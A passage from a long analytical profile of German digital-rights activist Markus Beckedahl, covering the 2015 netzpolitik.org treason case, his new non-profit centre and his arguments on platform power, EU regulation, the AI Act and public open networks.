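He had not done so by 3 August, when he phoned the state secretary to say that Dietrich's preliminary view was that at least one of the papers could be a state secret. She reminded him of their agreement, and he withdrew the commission that day. On 4 August he publicly complained of intolerable interference in the independence of the judiciary and said he had been following an order. Maas asked the federal president the same day to send him into early retirement.

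The ministry denied that any order was given. It said the two sides had agreed on the plan before anyone knew what Dietrich thought, and that they had not discussed his likely findings. The important conversations took place by phone, so no letters exist to settle the dispute.

Range's complaint was legally weak. The Federal Prosecutor General is not a judge, and the law allows the justice minister to supervise him and give him instructions in individual cases, as long as these respect the duty to prosecute crimes. But Range had a point about the procedure, because Maas had already voiced his doubts in public when he replaced an outside expert with his own officials. Dietrich, who had a personal stake in the matter, remarked that Maas had announced the ministry's opinion and its result at the same time. Waiting until late August for the outside opinion would have embarrassed the government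 but made the outcome harder to attack.

The ministry delivered its assessment on 6 August and found no state secret. Gerhard Altvater, standing in for Range, agreed and closed the case on 10 August, as DW's *'Netzpolitik' treason probe dropped* (2015) reported. In *Verfahrenseinstellung gegen netzpolitik.org war überfällig*, the Social Democrats' legal spokesman, Fechner (2015), gave lack of intent as a further ground for closing the case.

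The search for the leaker went on. Altvater passed it to local prosecutors as a suspected breach of official secrecy, but they never found the source.

Beckedahl was not satisfied and demanded to know whether the authorities had monitored him and Meister for nearly three months, and who in the government had known about the case. On surveillance, the government replied that the federal criminal police had only made standard, low-level requests for information. NDR later reported that investigators had also looked into bank accounts, apparently hoping to find a payment that would lead them to the source.

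According to the answer to the second question, a department head in the interior ministry had supported the second complaint, and the state secretary for security knew about both. The minister, Thomas de Maizière, said he first heard of the matter in late July. The chancellery knew in general terms about the complaints from April, but said it did not know about the treason investigation. Beckedahl's 2021 claim that the chancellery and the interior ministry had covered for Maaßen is therefore better supported for the ministry than for the chancellery.

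### Donations and attention

Supporters donated more than 100,000 euros within ten days toward the site's expected legal costs. Visitors overloaded the website, so people shared the account number on Twitter, where it became a trending topic. Beckedahl later joked to Peteranderl that the donations were something like venture capital from the Verfassungsschutz.

The money helped the newsroom grow, but Meister said the affair had not permanently doubled donations, and that there isn't a treason case every year. The recognition may have lasted longer. Beckedahl recalled that established journalists, who had thought of the site as "something with the internet", suddenly had to look up its editors' names.

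The surveillance plans got much less attention than the journalists. Beckedahl had hoped that the case would start the wide debate that the original articles had not. Soon after the case closed, Fritzsche (2015) complained in *Überwachung ist kein Thema* that the discussion neglected what the papers revealed, and thought the expansion of surveillance was, if anything, the bigger scandal. The protest demanded only that prosecutors leave two reporters alone, and it succeeded within days, whereas stopping an intelligence service from hiring analysts would have required a majority in parliament.

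### The promised reform

Maas promised to reform the treason provisions to better protect the press. In August 2015 his ministry was still examining whether the law properly balanced press freedom and external security, and would not say whether it needed changing. In October 2016 the Greens tried to force the issue with a Bundestag motion, *Lehren aus den Ermittlungen hinsichtlich Landesverrats* (Ströbele, Rößner and colleagues, 2016). A year later the newspaper taz asked what had become of the minister's plan.

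On 11 September 2021, Beckedahl and the netzpolitik.org team received the Fritz Bauer Prize, which the Humanistische Union has awarded since 1968 in memory of the Frankfurt prosecutor who brought the Auschwitz trials to court. Edward Snowden is among the earlier winners. Accepting the prize, Beckedahl said nothing had happened since Maas's promise, and he blamed ministries run by the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party. He said Sections 94 and 95 still threatened investigative journalists. Meanwhile, the governing coalition had given the Verfassungsschutz new surveillance powers, including the use of spyware, which he considered a further threat to the press.

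In her address at the ceremony, Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger said that a good yardstick for journalism was whether it was uncomfortable enough to bother Maaßen. But an article can annoy an intelligence chief and still be wrong or reckless. A better defence of Meister's articles is that they informed the public about a surveillance programme and were not shown to have caused harm.

It is uncertain whether the provisions have changed since 2021. The definition of a state secret stayed essentially the same from 1968 until at least 2016, and heise online's long 2025 account of the affair mentions no reform. A major change before that account is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

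On the tenth anniversary in 2025, Beckedahl told his newsletter's subscribers that those ten days had been the most eventful of his life. He had to calm his mother, who had read on teletext that he faced anything from a year to life in prison. He now described the case as a targeted attack on independent media by right-wing people in positions of responsibility. That motive is his inference. Maaßen's later move to the far right makes it more plausible to many people, but it isn't evidence of what Maaßen intended in 2015. Stephan Mayer, then the Christian Democrats' domestic policy spokesman, had said the service was only reacting to one leak after another.

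Beckedahl also regretted that the quick end had denied him and Meister the chance to prove their innocence in court. His regret has a sound legal basis, though a trial would have been a heavy burden on the two journalists. Prosecutors closed the case based on an assessment that only some members of parliament could read, and no judge ever decided whether papers like these can be state secrets, so another prosecutor could reach a different conclusion. Beckedahl expected to wait at least another 20 years to see the files.

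## Leaving netzpolitik.org and starting a new centre

In August 2022, Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang took over from Beckedahl as joint editors-in-chief of netzpolitik.org. He left the site altogether in March 2024 and published a farewell text about what he had learned in twenty years. By his count, the newsroom had almost 20 people in early 2026.

*Jenseits der Plattformlogik* ("Beyond the logic of platforms"), an essay Beckedahl published later, in 2026, suggests why he wanted to do something else. He wrote that in recent years he had become more aware of a communication problem across digital civil society, meaning the associations, campaigners and non-profit media that work on digital rights. Their subjects concerned everyone, but they seldom managed to explain to large numbers of people how these subjects affected them. A specialist news site is poorly placed to solve that problem,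 since most of its readers already care about digital rights.

He kept his role at re:publica. His 2026 speaker's profile on Sched, a website for conference programmes, lists him as its head of curation.

### A small company with one large funder

In May 2025 netzpolitik.org announced that Beckedahl was setting up the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The Centre is a *gGmbH*, a non-profit limited company. Supporters can donate but don't become voting members. Critics had complained about a similar arrangement at Digitale Gesellschaft, and this time Beckedahl chose a legal form that doesn't imply supporters will have a say.

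The Centre's entry in the Bundestag's public lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists Beckedahl as managing director and Benjamin von der Ahe, a co-founder of Digitale Gesellschaft, as his deputy. Both lobby for the Centre, as do Ramak Molavi, Joris Kanowski and Michael Kolain. Kolain advised a parliamentary group on digital policy until January 2025.

In 2025 the Centre received between 290,001 and 300,000 euros in donations. About nine tenths of this, between 260,001 and 270,000 euros, came from the Demokratie-Stiftung Campact, a foundation linked to the campaigning organisation Campact. The Centre declared no public grants above 10,000 euros.

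Netzpolitik.org, by contrast, was funded by many small donations, so losing any one donor would not have closed it. Beckedahl describes the Campact money as a small basic grant and wants donations to fund the Centre in the long run. The Centre operated for only part of 2025, which left it little time to build a donor base. Until that base widens, it will depend on Campact's foundation, though it is independent of ministries and technology companies.

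Lobbying took up a tenth of one full-time post in 2025 and cost at most 10,000 euros. The register lists two position papers, both sent to members of parliament and the federal digital ministry. In the first, from September 2025, the Centre calls for a federal programme, with its own budget line, to support the Fediverse, a network of independent social platforms that exchange posts through open standards. In the second, from May 2026, it calls for legal changes to deal with "companion AI", chatbots that respond to users' emotions and, in the Centre's view, can make people dependent through flattery and simulated closeness.

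The Centre also publishes a weekly newsletter and quick commentary on the news. In 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the government's digital summit that AI policy was social policy. Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain welcomed his words in their comment for the Centre, *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), but pointed out that the summit had hardly any critical or civil-society speakers.

### Explaining the net to newsrooms

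Beckedahl wants the Centre to explain technical developments to journalists, most of whom, he argues, are generalists with too little time to make sense of them. He says many also feel "intellectual shame" and don't dare to admit that they don't understand everything. They also can't always find someone to explain it quickly. The Centre prepares material while an event is still news and tries to show how a decision affects particular groups, from teenagers to 70-year-olds.

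Ground News' *Beckedahl Establishes Center for Digital Rights and Democracy* carries a summary by the media service Medienrot that presents the Centre as a civil-society alternative to associations such as Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry. Such associations already comment quickly when something happens. If a reporter has an hour to write a story and only Bitkom is available to comment, its view is likely to shape the article, even if the reporter has no sympathy for it.

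This makes it sensible to spend money on speed, but a journalist who can't judge Bitkom's explanation still can't judge the Centre's. In his essay, Beckedahl speaks of helping newsrooms understand what is going on. The Centre's donation page, *Big Tech hat Geld, Netzwerke und direkten Zugang zur Politik* (2026), makes donors a narrower promise, that the Centre enables journalists to report *critically* on Big Tech. The Centre would do well to give journalists documents along with its quotes, as netzpolitik.org often did.

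Communication may also not be the main obstacle. Beckedahl says more than 80 per cent of people in Germany use WhatsApp. Many have probably heard that Meta owns it and have some idea of what Meta does with data. They stay because their families and sports clubs use it. A better explanation won't get them to leave unless the others leave too. Beckedahl's proposals for public networks, discussed below, address that problem more directly than press work does.

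### Who controls the platforms and the servers

In June 2025 Beckedahl gave the keynote at the annual conference of Netzwerk Recherche, an association of investigative journalists. He turned it into an essay for Blätter, *Die Entkernung der Demokratie* (2025) ("The hollowing out of democracy"), and reused much of it in the 2026 essay. He argues that a handful of companies, some of them in the hands of one person, control both the places where people talk politics and the computers that states and media depend on. If the owners side with an authoritarian government, he argues, their control over both endangers democracy.

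His main example among the platforms is Twitter, now X. He had more than 400,000 followers there at his peak and no longer posts. He accuses Elon Musk of having the algorithm favour Musk's own account, including during the campaign in which Musk supported Donald Trump. Beckedahl writes that politicians and journalists each stay on X because the other group is there. He advises newsrooms to stop quoting and embedding posts from X, since most politicians publish the same things elsewhere.

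Another example is weaker. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, reports in a memoir that the company's board discussed boosting parties like the far-right AfD to get friendlier regulation. In the 2026 essay, Beckedahl asks how anyone knows that this hasn't already happened. The question is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the algorithms, but it isn't evidence that Facebook boosted any party.

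He says that 99 per cent of computers in public administration run on Microsoft, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon share the cloud market among themselves. He asks readers to imagine that reporters find material about the Trump family in a leak like the Panama Papers, Trump imposes sanctions on their newsroom, and Microsoft switches off its systems. He also cites the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, but overstates its scope when he says it obliges American companies and their foreign subsidiaries to work with US intelligence services. The act lets American investigators demand data that US providers store abroad, usually with a warrant, whereas the intelligence services rely mainly on other laws. His practical concern is still valid, because American authorities can obtain data from a server in Frankfurt if an American company runs it.

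He also warns about surveillance by Germany's own authorities. Police in several federal states use analysis software from the American company Palantir, and the federal government plans data retention and biometric video surveillance. If the AfD came to power in a state, it would inherit the surveillance systems its predecessors had built. Beckedahl therefore calls data protection the fire protection of democracy, and collecting little data its emergency exit.

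He is describing a government that replaces the heads of agencies and ignores rules. Such a government could ignore data protection law too, but it couldn't search records that nobody had collected. His scenario is therefore a good reason to oppose data retention today, but not to trust legal limits on who may look at the data later.

### Enforcing European law

Beckedahl credits the EU with finally making rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest companies from shutting out competitors. He thinks the European Commission enforces both timidly. Under the DSA it has mostly pursued porn sites and TikTok, he writes, and under the DMA it acted against Apple and Meta only because it had announced a year earlier that it would. Data protection has a similar problem because responsibility often falls to Ireland, which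 earns well from the technology companies based there.

Beckedahl suspects the European Commission of a conflict of interest, because it polices American platforms while negotiating tariffs with the American government. In the 2026 essay he asks whether Europe is trading democratic principles for lower duties on cars. His concern is sound whatever the officials' motives, because Washington can use the threat of tariffs to influence how the Commission polices platforms.

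In December 2025, after Beckedahl's first essay, the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the DSA over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X is the platform he complains about most, and the fine came in the middle of a trade dispute, but he repeated the line about porn sites and TikTok in an essay in early 2026. The fine was small for a company of X's size, so he could still call the enforcement timid, but the claim that the Commission spares Musk is now harder to defend.

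He also asks why Europe has no rules for transparent algorithmic filters, but the DSA already obliges platforms to explain the main criteria by which they recommend content, and the largest must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Beckedahl would have a stronger case if he asked whether anyone outside the companies can check those explanations.

The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Beckedahl considers it imperfect but better than nothing. He says that politicians' changes are weakening it before it can have any effect, and that they are using the reduction of bureaucracy as a pretext for deregulation.

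The Commission put forward its main proposal in November 2025, between his two essays. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. AI built into regulated products such as machinery would get until August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards for complying with the rules were late, and that simpler rules would save companies money.

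The delay had a real justification. A company can hardly test its product against an unfinished standard, and a small European firm would find it harder than Google to guess what the standard will require. Keeping the original date might therefore have helped the companies Beckedahl wants to restrain. But the Commission also proposed to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and to stop requiring providers who decide that their system is not high-risk after all to enter it in a public database. The late standards don't explain either change, so "deregulation" is a fair word for both. The database would have been useful to watchdogs like the one Beckedahl runs.

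He goes too far in suggesting that the Act was weakened before it could have any effect. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025.

Beyond enforcement, he wants to break up Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He argues that they have built near-monopolies across several markets, obstruct competition and endanger democracy. He gives the idea one paragraph in the 2026 essay and doesn't say which authority should break them up or how they should be divided. Because the companies are American, a full break-up would probably need American courts or lawmakers. It would also not address his concern about X, since X is not particularly large and he attributes the trouble there to its owner.

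### What the state buys

In *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* ("Becoming digitally sovereign through more dependence?"), published by the Centre in October 2026, Beckedahl argued that the German government can change its own purchases without waiting for Brussels or Washington. Digital sovereignty here means that a state can run its digital infrastructure without depending on foreign companies or governments. He compares Germany's pursuit of it to giving up smoking, which people want to do, but not today.

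By Beckedahl's figures, the federal government pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licences and invests an amount in the low tens of millions in alternatives. As the country's largest IT customer, it could create a market for European and open-source suppliers by ordering from them reliably. Instead, he writes, it encourages American companies to build data centres in Germany, believing that close ties will keep the country safe. The intelligence services, including the Verfassungsschutz, are to share secrets through Google's cloud software. The government would run the software itself, but he notes that it would still depend on Google for updates.

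In his view, each shock since the Snowden revelations of 2013 has led to a brief debate, then relief, and then more dependence than before. His most useful example is from June 2026, when American export controls suddenly made the AI models Mythos and Fable unavailable until Washington lifted the controls at the end of the month. Unlike the story about a newsroom under sanctions, this really happened, and it shows that a supplier can fail its customers without wanting to.

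On the day that Anthropic, the American company that makes those models, listed on the stock market, Beckedahl wrote *Anthropic-Börsengang stellt erneut die digitale Machtfrage* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic's listing raises the question of digital power again"). He said that seven people would have total control of the company. In his reading, they believed that only they could handle dangerous AI responsibly and so had to win the race to build it. His objection doesn't depend on that reading, because he thinks nobody should have to rely on seven people making the right decisions, however good their intentions.

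He asked who pays for damage that AI causes, and called for switching AI providers to become as easy as switching mobile phone companies, with customers able to take their data and workflows with them. He also said public bodies should prefer open models that they can inspect and run on their own servers. These models may be less capable, which matters little for sorting letters but more for demanding work.

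In the same text he predicted that the new AI millionaires would use philanthropy to steer public debate, and that this money was guaranteed to serve the donors' interests more than the public's. That is a strong claim about gifts that nobody has yet made. A sceptic could also ask whose interests the Centre's own funding serves, since nine tenths of its income comes from one foundation, though the sums are far smaller and the Centre declares them.

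### Ten per cent for public networks

Beckedahl asks for many small services that can exchange posts because they use the same open protocols, such as ActivityPub, on which the Fediverse runs, or the AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky uses. He describes this as a bazaar instead of a cathedral, an old image from open-source programming. He doesn't want a European Facebook, which he expects people would discuss endlessly without building.

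He would build this around Germany's public broadcasters. Their online video libraries have millions of user accounts and must respect data protection, so viewers could discuss a programme there instead of on YouTube. He thinks the staff who already run the broadcasters' Facebook and Instagram pages could moderate these discussions. He also wants to require broadcasters and public authorities to keep at least one official account on an open platform, since platforms grow through content.

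Some of this work has begun. In the Public Spaces Incubator, German broadcasters and public broadcasters from four other countries are developing open-source tools for better online debate. The innovation unit of the regional broadcaster SWR joined Mastodon and a Bavarian media lab in offering six fellowships of 10,000 euros each for projects in the Fediverse. Beckedahl finds these efforts encouraging but much too small. In the 2025 essay he proposed spending ten per cent of public broadcasting's budget on technological sovereignty.

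The licence fee brings in nearly nine billion euros a year, so he is asking for close to 900 million. The six fellowships cost 60,000 euros in total. Even supporters of the aim may wonder how broadcasters could sensibly spend 15,000 times as much within a few years.

Germany's federal states did not approve even the modest increase in the broadcasting fee that an independent commission had recommended for 2025. Without a higher fee, spending ten per cent on software would leave that much less for everything else, including the journalism that Beckedahl wants to protect. And if parliaments fixed the share by law, politicians would decide how broadcasters spend a tenth of their income, which would be hard to reconcile with his demand that the new networks stay at a distance from the state.

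He argues that time is short, because the AfD could attack or even paralyse public broadcasting if it wins power in some of the states. But that danger is also a reason against building the new public sphere on broadcasters. Open protocols partly address this, because the network can survive the loss of one operator if independent groups run their own servers, and others can reuse the code. User accounts and paid moderators would be harder to replace.

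The greatest difficulty is getting people to join an open network. As Beckedahl describes it, each group stays on X because the other does. The small services on an open network can connect with one another, but that doesn't bring over friends who remain on Instagram. Requiring every ministry to have a second account there would be worthwhile because citizens could read announcements without using X, but it would give few people a reason to spend their free time on the network.

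For that reason, the cheaper parts of his plan look better than the ten per cent. Official accounts and comment sections in the video libraries would show fairly soon whether people want to use such places and whether the broadcasters can moderate them. The budget could start small and grow if the results are good.
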